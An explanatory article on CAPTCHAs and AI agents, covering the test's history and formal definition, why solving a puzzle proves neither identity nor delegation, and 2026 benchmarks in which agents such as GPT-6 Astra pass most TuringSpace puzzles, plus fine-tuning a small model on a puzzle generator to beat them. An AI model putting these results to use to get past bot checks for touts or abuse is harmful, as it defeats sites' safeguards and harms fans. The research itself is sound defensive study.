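# Human-verification challenges and the identity of AI agents: what a CAPTCHA can and cannot prove

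## What a counterparty wants to know, and what a CAPTCHA asks

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test, meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, that a website uses to decide who may proceed. The name stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. The user may have to retype a warped word, click every photograph of a bus in a grid, or tick a box beside a statement that they are not a robot. Websites use these tests to protect things that a program could otherwise take or spoil in large numbers, such as free email accounts, comment sections, online polls and concert tickets.

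For most of the history of human-verification tests, the programs they had to detect were scripts, which follow fixed steps and do not reason about what they encounter. An AI agent is a program that runs on an AI model, decides its own next steps and acts on them, for example by operating a web browser. AI agents now pass many CAPTCHAs, often while doing a task for a person. The website, business, person or other agent that an AI agent deals with during the task is its counterparty. The counterparty usually has reasons to want to know what it is dealing with.

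### Ada's two tickets

Suppose Ada tells her AI agent to buy two concert tickets. The agent opens the ticket site, chooses seats and reaches the payment page. The seller must then decide whether to accept the order.

Companies already offer services that do most of this errand. Ticketmaster advertises a feature of Google's AI search in which a fan asks for two tickets to a named concert, standing if possible, and Google's AI searches ticket sites and sends the fan to Ticketmaster's checkout. Bandwagon's *You can now ask Google Gemini to find your next concert* reports that since August 2026 fans can also choose their seats in Google's Gemini assistant, then go to Ticketmaster with those seats already selected. In both cases a person completes the purchase on Ticketmaster's own pages, whereas Ada's agent does that step too.

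Ticket sites have reason to be wary of automated buyers. In an opinion piece, *The bots are stealing the last human part of music*, Anderson (2026) cites UK government research in which a single ticketing platform blocked more than 40 million bot attempts in one month. He describes bots that buy seats before fans can, then relist them at a large markup. But the number of blocked attempts doesn't show how many buyers were using bots, or whether any of them was a fan using a program to buy two seats.

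What the site would like to know about its visitor comes apart into five questions:

1. Is this a human?
2. Is it one distinct human, and not somebody who has already bought under another name?
3. Is it an AI agent?
4. Which agent is it, and who runs it?
5. For whom does it act, and with what permission?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. A tout who buys by hand under forty names is human, but he is one person posing as forty. A visitor that is not human may be a script or an AI agent, and an AI agent may be a well-known company's shopping assistant or something the tout built last night. Even an agent whose operator the site knows and trusts may be exceeding its instructions. Ada may have allowed it to spend up to a hundred pounds, or she may have allowed nothing, because a thief has got into her account. Her permission for the agent to do stated things on her behalf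 is called a delegation, and the site cannot work out its terms from the agent's behaviour.

In the honest version of the story, the visitor is an AI agent run by the company that sells it to Ada, and it has her permission to buy two seats on her behalf. If the site allows two tickets per fan, it matters most that the purchase is for one real fan and that she authorised it. Whether a human moved the mouse matters much less. The agent could tell the site some of this. If it doesn't say that it is an AI, it is an undeclared agent, and the site has to infer what it can from the visit.

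In discussions of human-verification checks, "personhood" means being human. Philosophers and lawyers also use the word for moral or legal standing, such as having interests that count morally or being able to own property and sue. A ticket site that checks for personhood is not judging whether a user has either kind of standing.

### What the visitor sees

The oldest family of CAPTCHAs uses distorted text. The visitor sees an image of letters or words that a program has bent, crowded together or covered with clutter, and types them. *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (Baird and Popat, 2002) describes several early designs. The search engine AltaVista showed random letters in mixed typefaces, each rotated and resized. Yahoo used a single English word, warped and crossed with white lines. PayPal spaced its characters widely and printed a grid of dashed lines over them.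 For people who cannot see the image, some sites play a distorted recording of the characters.

All these designs depend on an ability gap, the difference between the share of people and the share of machines that solve a given task. Baird, with Richard Fateman and Allison Coates of Berkeley, tested for such a gap by degrading images of printed words to imitate bad printing and scanning. They showed the images to ten Berkeley graduate students and three commercial text-reading programs. Within a certain range of settings, the students could always read the words and the programs never could. The students are a small and unrepresentative sample of web users, but the trial shows the kind of gap a designer looks for.

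In 2014 Google, which runs the widely used CAPTCHA service reCAPTCHA, introduced an image-selection test in which the visitor picks every picture that matches a clue. Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, gave cats and turkeys as examples and pointed out that tapping photographs on a phone is much less tedious than typing distorted text. The buses, stairs and traffic signals that people now associate with CAPTCHAs come from tests of this kind.

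A behavioural test assesses how a visitor acts, including movement, timing and browser signals, as well as whether an answer is right. The familiar example is the checkbox, where the tick alone proves nothing because any script can make it. According to Shet, Google's software considers how the visitor engages with the CAPTCHA before, during and after the click, and shows a puzzle only when it cannot confidently classify the visitor. In one week soon after the launch, more than 60% of reCAPTCHA traffic on WordPress and more than 80% on the game shop Humble Bundle got the version with no puzzle. Google had a strong reason to make the change, because its own researchers had built a system that read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy.

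Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation describes a service with no box to tick. It runs in the background and gives the site a score between 0.0 and 1.0 for each request, with 0.5 as the suggested starting threshold. The site decides how to use the score. It might require a second proof of identity from a low-scoring visitor who tries to log in, or send a low-scoring comment to a moderator. The visitor may never learn that there was a test. If Ada shops on the site herself and gets a low score, she is a false positive, a person wrongly flagged as a machine, and she notices only that the site has become harder to use.

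On that scale, Google describes 0.0 as very likely a bot and 1.0 as very likely "a good interaction", which is not quite the same as a human.

Some newer challenges don't fit neatly into any of these families. Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification* page describes one where the visitor gestures at a camera and software extracts 21 coordinates from the knuckles of the hand. Visitors who cannot do this still get a visual or audio puzzle.

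### Where the test came from

The computer scientist Moni Naor described the idea before the name "CAPTCHA" existed. His unpublished 1996 manuscript, *Verification of a human in the loop*, proposed that a web service make the sender of a query solve a problem before the service processes the query. The problem should be of a kind that humans find easy and that the best known programs fail a non-negligible fraction of the time. Naor did not build a test.

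During the American elections of 1996, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation ran an online opinion poll in which voters had to click on a flag, displayed at a random place on the screen, before entering an opinion. *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems* (2001), a patent on the system the company developed next, describes the poll. AltaVista, then Digital's search engine, let anyone submit a web address for indexing, and some people used scripts to submit addresses in bulk and push their pages up the rankings. In 1997 Andrei Broder and his colleagues designed a filter to block these automated submissions.

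The filter worked much as a text CAPTCHA does today. The server chose a short string of random characters (the patent suggests eight), distorted it, laid it over a confusing background such as a maze, and sent the picture to the visitor. It also sent a scrambled code computed from the right answer, the time, the request and a secret that only the server knew. The visitor typed a guess and returned it with the code. The server ran the same computation on the guess and granted the request if the two codes matched and no more than about five minutes had passed. This meant the server didn't have to store every puzzle it sent out. Broder told Baird and Popat in January 2002 that the system had been in use for over a year and had cut automated submissions by more than 95%.

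Programs were joining Yahoo's chat rooms and pointing people to advertising sites, and in September 2000 Yahoo's chief scientist, Udi Manber, took the problem to Manuel Blum and his students at Carnegie Mellon University. Blum, Luis von Ahn and John Langford listed the properties a good test should have. A machine should be able to generate and grade it, people should be able to take it quickly, and it should admit virtually all humans and reject virtually all programs. It should also resist attack for many years, even if the attackers know exactly how it works. They called such a test a CAPTCHA, and Yahoo adopted a simplified version of one of their designs. In 2003 *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, formally defined the term, tying success on the test to solving a hard AI problem. The paper credited Naor with the first mention of the idea and AltaVista with the first practical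 example.

Manber had asked for an "easy to use reverse Turing test", and people still describe CAPTCHAs that way. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine by teletype and tries to tell which is the person. A CAPTCHA reverses the roles, with a program as the judge and a human trying to pass as human. The Carnegie Mellon group disliked the phrase "reverse Turing test" because others had used it for a game in which both players pretend to be computers. It is also easy to confuse with "reverse CAPTCHA", a test meant to be easy for AI agents and too hard or too fast for people.

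### One question out of five

A CAPTCHA addresses only one of the site's five questions, whether the visitor is human. The right answer to a distorted string is the same eight characters whether Ada types them, or her neighbour, or a tout on his fortieth account. A correct answer is evidence that something able to read the string produced it. It doesn't identify the visitor, link them to earlier visits, or show on whose instructions anybody acted. Behavioural tests collect far more data, but the site still receives a single score on a scale from bot to good interaction.

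An early online poll shows how easily checking that a voter is human can be confused with checking that each vote comes from a different person. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science, and recorded their network addresses to prevent repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, while every other school received fewer than 1,000. Von Ahn and colleagues concluded that an online poll cannot be trusted unless only humans can vote in it. That condition seems necessary but is not sufficient, because a student willing to keep retyping distorted words could have kept voting. A CAPTCHA makes each vote take human effort, but limiting each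 person to one vote requires some other kind of evidence.

The people who built the first tests knew that users might need to prove other things besides being human. In January 2002 Blum, Baird and Popat held a workshop on what they called human interactive proofs, a class of tests by which a person shows over a network that she belongs to some group. Their examples were proving that she is human, that she is an adult, and that she is herself and no one else. Every commercial use that Baird and Popat knew of at the time relied on people reading better than machines, and so tested only whether the user was human. The AltaVista patent also describes how the server can issue a personal password to a user who has behaved responsibly for a trial period. The password excuses the user from further puzzles, and the site then relies on a record of who the visitor is.

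Ada's agent fits badly into this scheme. The inventors wrote in the patent that service providers would like to refuse automated "agents" operating "on behalf of users". They meant scripts and similar programs, most of which they had good reason to consider a nuisance. Shet's 2014 description of the checkbox keeps the same division, with the software deciding whether a visitor is a human or "an abusive agent". Neither description allows for a program that a genuine customer has sent to buy two seats. If Ada's agent fails the CAPTCHA, the site turns away a sale it might have wanted. If the agent passes, the site wrongly treats it as a human visitor, and the operator still knows nothing about Ada.

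In April 2026 Google launched Fraud Defense. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presents the platform as a way to verify the legitimacy of "bots, humans, and AI agents". A site can write rules that admit or block visitors by risk score, type of automation and agent identity, and Google says it is connecting the identities of agents with those of people. When an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, the site can require a human to scan a QR code. reCAPTCHA remains the defence against bots, while an agent's identity is now a separate input to the site's rules. Zhen's post is a product announcement and gives no figures on how well the platform recognises agents.

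## The premise of the CAPTCHA, stated exactly

When a ticket site shows Ada a distorted word, it assumes that people can read the word and programs can't. Von Ahn and colleagues stated this kind of assumption formally in their 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, published at Eurocrypt, a cryptography conference. Cryptographers try to state exactly what must be true for a system to be secure, so that others can attack the assumption directly, and the Carnegie Mellon group wanted to treat CAPTCHAs the same way.

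"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" could not prove that no program would ever pass, because it counts the human brain as a program, and the brain passes. It relies instead on problems that AI researchers already believed to be hard.

### A test that people can pass

The example below uses Yahoo's single-word test. Mori and Malik's *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* reports that the test's word list has 561 words. The other numbers in the example are invented.

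A test V is a program that exchanges messages with a visitor and always ends by accepting or rejecting. A visitor's success over V is the probability that V accepts, taken over the random choices on both sides. If Ada reads 95 out of every 100 of Yahoo's pictures correctly, her success is 0.95. The visitor may know exactly how V works, including its code and word list. Only V's random choices are hidden, which in this example are the word it picked and how it distorted the letters.

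V is "(α, β)-human executable" if at least a share α of the human population has success greater than β. If nine people in ten can each read more than 85% of the pictures, the test is (0.9, 0.85)-human executable. These numbers can't be worked out from the code, so the test has to be tried on people. Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that the results also depend on who those people are, since a colour-blind visitor may do badly on a test that relies on telling colours apart. They had in mind tests that most people pass nearly every time, but the formal definition sets no minimum for α, so a test that shuts out one person in ten can still qualify.

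### A problem that machines cannot yet solve

The paper defines an AI problem as having three parts. S is the set of possible questions, D is the probability of each question coming up, and f gives the right answer to each. For Yahoo's test, S is every picture the program could draw of its 561 words. D comes from picking a word and then a distortion at random, and f matches each picture to its word.

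A program is a "(δ, τ) solution" to the problem if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never takes longer than τ. The problem is "(δ, τ)-hard" if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that it is hard to find one. For example, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 30 seconds, the problem is hard if no current program can read at least 10% of the pictures in at most 30 seconds each, and researchers agree that such a program is hard to find. Typing the same word every time would succeed about once in 561 attempts, or 0.2%, so only values of δ above that are interesting.

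"Hard" here describes what experts believe at a given date. Von Ahn and colleagues defended this definition by pointing out that cryptography also rests on shared beliefs, such as that nobody could factor a 1024-bit number in a reasonable time. They admitted that their assumption was more questionable than some in cryptography, because many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually.

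A hard AI problem is suitable for a CAPTCHA only if a computer can generate the questions together with their answers. Distorted text meets this condition because the program picks the word before distorting it, so it never has to read the image. *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019), a survey, classes CAPTCHAs as puzzles with a trapdoor, meaning a piece of information that makes a hard problem easy for whoever holds it, in this case the tester.

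The test may not depend on any other secret. Von Ahn and colleagues imagined a tester with a large secret book. The tester shows the visitor a paragraph, either from the book or from a text-generating program, and asks whether it makes sense. This might well separate people from computers, but the researchers refused to call it a CAPTCHA because anyone who got hold of the book could beat it without any advance in AI.

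### From passing the test to solving the problem

V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and there is a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem and a program A such that, for any program B with success greater than η over V, Aᴮ is a (δ, τ) solution to the problem. Here Aᴮ is A with the ability to call B as a subroutine, and the time B takes is counted. Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. It leaves open whether such a B exists, but anyone who has one can use A to solve the AI problem.

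For distorted words the recipe is trivial. Suppose a tout has written a program B that passes Yahoo's test 25% of the time within the 30-second limit. Given a distorted picture, A runs B on it and returns B's answer. Aᴮ is therefore right 25% of the time, so the tout has done what the researchers agreed was hard to do even 10% of the time. Since passing the test and solving the problem are the same task, the thresholds η and δ are equal. This test is a (0.9, 0.85, 0.1)-CAPTCHA.

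The recipe takes more work when the test asks an easier question than the AI problem. In MATCHA, the visitor sees a clean picture and a distorted one and says whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. The tester flips a coin to decide whether it is. The visitor fails with a wrong reply, passes with a correct "match", and goes to another round after a correct "no match". The underlying AI problem is to find a distorted picture's original in the whole collection.

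To solve that problem with a program B that is good at MATCHA, A pairs the distorted picture with every original in turn and asks B about each pair. It then chooses at random among the originals that B called a match. If the collection holds n pictures and B's success is above η, von Ahn and colleagues proved that A finds the right original with probability

δ ≥ η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)).

With 100 pictures and a success of 0.99, this comes to 0.99 / 3, or 0.33. Blind guessing would find the original once in a hundred tries. The guarantee for A is lower than B's own score because A gives B 99 wrong pairs for every right one, and each mistaken "match" adds a wrong picture to the shortlist. A program that always replies "match" recognises nothing but passes MATCHA half the time. The formula's guarantee for it is rightly less than 0.005, which is worse than guessing.

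If a site still finds a 10% pass rate for programs too high, it can repeat the test. Requiring two correct answers in a row cuts the program's chance from 10% to 1%, but a person who reads 90% of the pictures correctly then passes only 81% of the time. If the site instead requires two correct answers out of three, the person passes about 97% of the time and the program about 3%. Von Ahn and colleagues showed that repetition can widen any ability gap, however small, until the test separates people from programs almost perfectly. But the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap one tenth as wide can take a hundred times as many rounds, and few people would read several hundred distorted words to pass a test.

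### What the win-win argument concedes

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that building a CAPTCHA on a useful AI problem creates a "win-win situation". Websites can tell people from computers until someone writes a program that passes, at which point the AI problem has been solved. They gave several uses for programs that recognise distorted images, such as helping museum curators identify the painting in a photograph. They hoped that even malicious programmers would end up advancing the field.

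Yahoo's test had already reached the second outcome by the time the definition appeared. In the same paper, von Ahn and colleagues reported that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of Berkeley had a program that passed it about 80% of the time. Mori and Malik's own paper gives a success rate of 92% and concludes that Yahoo could no longer use the test to screen out bots. The Carnegie Mellon group understandably found this progress encouraging, but Yahoo had lost a filter. The two "wins" go to different people, and whoever relies on the test benefits only while programs can't pass it.

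The scientific win is also uncertain. Nobody had proved that a program able to pass Yahoo's test could read text distorted in other ways, so a program might in principle have passed by exploiting quirks of that one test. And the field learns something only if the person who breaks the test publishes the method. If a spammer keeps a working program private, researchers will still think the problem is hard, and the site will keep relying on its CAPTCHA.

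The argument assumes that programs will eventually pass the test. Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that most AI problems that had been precisely stated and publicised, including chess, had eventually been solved, and they recommended stating more problems precisely to speed this up. When a program solved the current problem, sites were to switch to another. Ten years later, in *GOTCHA Password Hackers!* (2013), a paper on using similar puzzles to protect passwords, Blum and two co-authors called the assumption that programs cannot solve such puzzles "almost certainly false" in the end, because if a brain can solve them, presumably some program can too. They thought it could still be reasonable to assume that known ideas were not enough to solve them.

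A CAPTCHA can reasonably rely on a problem that programs will eventually solve, because visitors must answer it within a short time. A program written next year cannot go back and open an email account today, whereas a method discovered in ten years could still expose an encrypted message that was meant to stay secret. Sites do need to notice when programs can solve the problem, and have another one ready. The replacement has to be easy for people, hard for programs and simple for a computer to generate, and nothing in the definition guarantees that such problems will keep turning up.

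### An ability is not a secret

A site can use a cryptographic challenge to check whether it is dealing with Ada in particular. It sends her phone a new random number, the phone signs the number with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against the matching public key it has on file. Like a CAPTCHA, this challenge is unpredictable, requires a prompt answer and works even if everyone knows the method. But Ada's phone passes because it holds a secret that other devices lack, whereas anyone who can read distorted words can pass a CAPTCHA.

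The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidelines on how online services should check who is logging in. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* base these checks on "proof of possession of one or more types of secrets". NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give tests for bots a much smaller role, as an optional step before a login attempt. The tests make it harder for an attacker to lock out the real user by using up the permitted wrong guesses.

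Cryptographers have also studied how to prove an ability. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power*, Yung imagined that the US National Security Agency had announced a fast way of factoring large numbers but wouldn't show anyone the algorithm. He gave a procedure by which the agency could prove it could do this without revealing how. Bellare and Goldreich generalised the idea in *Proving Computational Ability*. On their definition, a prover has demonstrated an ability if another program could solve the problem by using the prover as a black box. In the CAPTCHA reduction, A uses B in the same way.

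Bellare and Goldreich noted that a proof of ability can even identify someone. Alice could show that she can reverse a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to undo. This is evidence of who she is only because undoing the calculation takes either enormous computing power or a secret trapdoor, and Alice is the one who has the trapdoor.

Reading distorted text doesn't require a secret. Billions of people can do it, and a programmer can build a machine that does it without taking anything from them. This also makes a broken CAPTCHA harder to repair than a stolen key. If somebody steals Ada's phone, she can report it, and NIST requires the provider to be able to invalidate the key at once. Nobody can withdraw the ability to read from a program that has learned it. And if attackers become able to factor 1024-bit numbers, defenders can move to 2048-bit numbers, which are far harder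 to factor and add little work for honest users. CAPTCHAs have no equivalent of key length, because warping the letters further also makes them harder for people to read.

A valid signature shows that a device with the secret key responded, but some systems let users copy a key to several devices, so it may not be the expected one. The signature also doesn't show whether a person or a program used the key. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, point out that a person, a script and an AI agent can all enrol with the same operator and receive identical login tokens. A valid signature from Ada's key is good evidence that a site is dealing with her account, but it doesn't show whether she or her agent is using the account.

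### The four premises

Suppose that a visitor to the ticket site types the right word. To get from there to "let this visitor in", the site needs four premises:

1. People pass the test and machines fail it.
2. The gap between them lasts long enough for the site to use it.
3. Whoever solves the test is the one making the request.
4. Being human is what the site cares about.

The 2003 definition covers only the claim that people pass and machines fail, and it does not establish that any particular test meets this standard. For that, someone has to measure how well people do, and researchers have to agree that the underlying problem is hard for programs.

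The definition does not specify how long the gap will last. The symbol τ limits how long a program may compute, and "no current program" refers only to the present. The way CAPTCHAs are built gives a reason to expect the gap to be short. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) lists "learnability" as a persistent problem for CAPTCHAs, because if people can label examples of a task at scale, they will be able to train an AI model to do it. A CAPTCHA generates its questions together with their answers, which makes the test cheap to run but also means the examples are already labelled. Its code is also supposed to be public, so attackers can use it to generate practice material. Mori and Malik used that code to produce their test pictures, and remarked that it gave them a practically infinite supply.

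Xu and colleagues summarise the original premise as a task that is easy for humans and hard for AI, and conclude that such tasks are no longer hard for AI. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), which proposes replacement puzzles, describes existing defences as "merely speed bumps" for AI agents.

In his 1996 proposal, Naor already assumed that the solver is the requester. He wanted to verify that "a human is the one making a query", but a puzzle can at best show that a human answered the puzzle. The formal definition does not distinguish the two, because it describes only a single visitor who receives the picture and sends back the answer. Suppose the tout's program forwards each picture to a paid helper and returns what the helper types. The program passes easily, and Aᴮ now "solves" the hard AI problem, but a person did the reading and nobody has made any advance in AI. The reduction therefore holds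 only for programs that work without human help.

A hard puzzle can also fail because of a weakness in how the site delivers it. In *The AI Hardness of CAPTCHAs does not imply Robust Network Security*, Caine and Hengartner used a large American ticket agent as their example and concluded that a hard AI problem is necessary for a secure CAPTCHA but not sufficient.

The remaining premise is that being human is what matters to the site's operator. In the applications that von Ahn and colleagues described, the trouble often came from volume. Programs were opening thousands of free email accounts a minute, or could try every possible password for an account. Requiring a human was a stand-in for a speed limit. It works as long as people are slow and harmless enough, and as long as the operator would want to admit few of the programs that try to get in.

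The site's operator also draws a conclusion from a wrong answer, usually that the site should turn the visitor away. This conclusion requires stronger premises. Nearly all people must pass, not just most, because in the example above one person in ten may fail often. The operator must also want to avoid dealing with any machine, which is not true of a seller that would gladly serve Ada's agent.

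## Can a puzzle still separate people from machines?

A site that relies on a CAPTCHA assumes that people pass and machines fail, and that this gap lasts long enough to be useful. Researchers can check both assumptions by comparing how often people and programs pass the same puzzles. The comparison is simplest when the site judges only the answer and ignores how the visitor moved the mouse.

### Text, image grids and logic puzzles

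Computers learned to solve distorted-text puzzles first, with Mori and Malik's program in 2003 and later Google's own system. Image grids lasted longer, and many sites still use them. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* compared three models from 2025 on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges kept expiring.

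A CAPTCHA that visitors pass 60% of the time protects a site less than that rate suggests. If those who fail get a new grid and pass at the same rate on the second try, 84% will have passed after two attempts.

CAPTCHA companies had meanwhile turned to small logic games. In 2025 Luo and colleagues published Open CaptchaWorld, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) with about twenty types of web puzzle, such as counting dice, finding a path and matching rotated objects. Several of the same researchers tested newer models on these puzzles for *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, a February 2026 paper. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed every puzzle of one type, in which the visitor selects an animal. On "Bingo", where the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row, they passed 80–90% of the time. These types had therefore held up against models for about a year at most. According to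 the researchers, the models succeed because such games break down into a few short steps, and an agent can check each one before going on to the next.

### Puzzles designed to stop agents

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* proposes 27 replacements, each aimed at something agents do badly. In one, visitors count the holes in a set of shapes; in another, they work out which cube a flat pattern folds into; and in a third, they read text that is visible only because it moves against a noisy background. People with a computer-science background passed 98.8% of 268 attempts and took 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, passed 5.9%. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 3%, and one running on Gemini 3 Pro passed 1.3%.

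Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30% of a trial batch and people passed more than 90%. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it guarantees that at least one model will look weak, and other models probably share some of its weaknesses.

The human score also depends on who takes the test. Eight people without a computing background passed 85.2% of their 216 attempts, so a site would turn away about one in seven such people on the first try. The lowest scorer, who was between 80 and 90 years old, passed 66.7%.

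Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *TuringSpace*. Several of the puzzles rely on animation or timed clicks, but many agents see a web page only as a series of still screenshots. If a word is visible only while it moves, no single screenshot contains it, so no model could read it from one, however capable. A developer might solve this by giving the agent video, without any advance in AI.

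In the published scores, most of the gap between people and GPT-5.2 remains even without the puzzles that depend on motion or timing. Ten of the 27 puzzle types use moving images, and an eleventh requires timed clicks. GPT-5.2 attempted each type five times and failed all 55 attempts at those eleven. It passed eight of its 80 attempts at the other types, or 10%, while people passed nearly all of these still puzzles. Some of the agent's failures on the still puzzles came from clumsy handling of the page, though. In one jigsaw puzzle, it pressed "Submit" without dragging a piece.

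The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Flash a written hint for each type of puzzle. Its overall pass rate rose only from 3.2% to 6.4%, but its pass rate on a game of clicking red dots as they appear rose from 15% to 100%. A puzzle type can evidently stop being useful very quickly once somebody works out what the agent is missing.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* argues that attacks would cost too much to be worthwhile. GPT-5.2's 135 attempts cost $3,122, or about $390 per pass. But Gemini 3 Flash made 519 attempts for $6.50 and passed about 17 of them, at roughly 40 cents per pass. A ticket reseller could easily afford that, so a ticket site would have to rely on limiting the number of attempts.

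### TuringSpace

TuringSpace, published in November 2026 by researchers at Meta and several universities, avoids the problem of motion and timing. Everything the player needs is visible in still screenshots, and there is no time limit. The player clicks and drags on the page, sees the result and tries to correct it. In one puzzle, the player must get a sofa round the corner of a corridor, turning it again when it jams.

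There are 125 tasks, 25 for each of five spatial abilities:

- seeing which objects hide, hold up or contain others
- imagining how something looks after a turn, a fold or a cut
- adjusting an object until it is right, such as straightening a crooked photograph
- planning several moves ahead
- following a scene through up to 16 frames, which the player steps through one at a time.

Each task is a program that uses a random number to produce a new puzzle, along with a solution and a way to check the answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote these programs. The researchers ran each one on 100 random numbers to make sure its own solution worked and random clicking almost never did. A model then played each task while the researchers looked for shortcuts, and two researchers also played it themselves. Because the program starts from the answer, as with Yahoo's distorted words, an AI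 can write a test that AI models fail.

The table gives pass rates in percent. The last column is the share of tasks solved on all three instances used.

| | All tasks | Following a scene over time | Solved on all three instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1 | 94.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3 | 54.7 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
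| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 7.2 |

The "people" were three of the paper's authors, who had not helped build or review the tasks. Each played one instance of every task and took 33.1 seconds on average. They were presumably motivated and comfortable with computers, so a site's ordinary customers might well do worse.

Some of the models can score higher with more reasoning effort. Ding and colleagues ran most of them at medium effort because a person passes a CAPTCHA in about half a minute. When they varied the effort on one of the three puzzle sets, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 67.2% at the lowest setting to 83.2% at the highest, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 29.6% to 74.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score barely changed.

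These scores also depend on the agent being willing to solve the puzzles. The researchers told each model that the user had authorised it to do so, and if a Claude model stopped to ask, they told it that this was a test and that it should carry on. A site can't tell an agent that declines to solve a CAPTCHA for its user from one that is unable to.

When the three strongest models failed, the most common reason was that they misread the picture. These errors caused 57% of the 380 failures the researchers classified, and most involved depth, such as assuming the nearest glass was the fullest because it looked largest. Seeing the result of a move often didn't help. One model straightened a photograph, checked it, judged it level and submitted it three degrees off. None of the failures came from a click that missed its intended target.

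Nobody has published a like-for-like comparison of GPT-5.2, which scored 5.9% in February, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 74.1% in November. The puzzles differed, and TuringSpace did not exclude those that a model could solve. Even on its own, though, the November score is a bad sign for how long a gap between people and machines can last. The researchers had not yet released their puzzles, so GPT-6 Astra was presumably seeing them for the first time, and it still passed about three quarters of them. Even a new kind of puzzle may start with a gap of only 20 points.

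A site can learn little from one answer when the gap is that small. Suppose one visitor in ten is an agent as good as GPT-6 Astra and the rest are people as good as the three authors. The site can be 90% sure that a given visitor is human before the puzzle, and 92% sure after a correct answer. A wrong answer is stronger evidence, but about two thirds of the visitors who fail would still be human because people far outnumber agents.

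### Asking three times

The CAPTCHA's inventors proposed repeating the test when the gap between human and machine success rates was narrow. TuringSpace's figures make it possible to calculate how well this would work now.

Suppose the ticket site gives every visitor three puzzles, picked independently at random from the 125 tasks, and requires three correct answers. A person passes each puzzle with probability 0.941 and all three with probability 0.941³, or 83%. GPT-6 Astra passes all three with probability 0.741³, or 41%. Requiring three puzzles instead of one raises the share of the agent's attempts that the site stops from 26% to 59%, but it also raises the share of people turned away from 6% to 17%. Ada spends about 100 seconds on puzzles before she can pay for her tickets.

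In the table, GPT-6 Astra solved all three instances on 58.4% of tasks, more than it would have if the puzzles were independent, because the three were instances of the same task. If the model had the same 74.1% chance on every task, it would solve all three instances 41% of the time, just as with independent puzzles. If it could always do 74.1% of the tasks and never do the others, it would solve all three instances on 74.1% of tasks, and repetition would not lower its success rate. The measured figure is about halfway between these extremes. GPT-6 Astra solves some tasks reliably and others only sometimes or almost never, so a site gets less evidence from repeating one kind of puzzle than from mixing several kinds.

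People's failures were more scattered, with 22 failures spread over 19 tasks. Their measured rate, 84.8%, is close to the 83% expected if the puzzles were independent. This looks more like occasional slips than tasks that people can't do. But a different person played each instance, so 84.8% is the share of tasks that all three people solved, not how often one person would solve three in a row.

Accepting two correct answers out of three would admit 99% of people, but also 83% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts. To admit at least 95% of people and at most 5% of the agent's attempts, the site would need to set 33 puzzles and require at least 29 correct answers. At 33 seconds each, the puzzles would take about 18 minutes. This calculation optimistically assumes that nobody gets tired or gives up.

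A site could do better by using only the puzzles with the widest gap between people and models. On tasks that follow a scene over time, people scored 94.7% and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 54.7%. Requiring three correct answers on such puzzles would admit about 85% of people and 16% of that model's attempts. This is the most promising result for defenders in TuringSpace, but it rests on only 25 tasks.

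### Training on the puzzle generator

A puzzle generator can also produce practice puzzles for AI agents. Researchers have used the generators behind older kinds of CAPTCHA to train agents that solve most of those puzzles, and Ding and colleagues did the same with their own generator.

The researchers took Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 55,000 recorded puzzle solutions. Each solution showed the screenshots and the correct clicks and drags. To keep the training puzzles separate from the test puzzles, the researchers used different random numbers, pictures and objects for each set, and checked for and removed any matching layouts.

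The model's pass rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above the 32.0% of Kimi K3, a model more than 250 times its size. The two versions of the small model also ran with different prompts and settings, so some of the gain, though probably not most of it, may have come from those differences rather than from better spatial skill.

A pass rate of 33.1% is still far below people's 94.1%, and requiring three different puzzles in a row would stop 96% of this model's attempts. But it is worrying for defenders that the small model improved from 6.7% to 44.0% on tasks that follow a scene over time, which had looked like the best choice for a CAPTCHA. That is close to the 52.0% scored by GPT-6 Astra, which has no reported training of this kind. Ding and colleagues trained only this one small model, so it is unknown how much the same examples would help a much stronger one.

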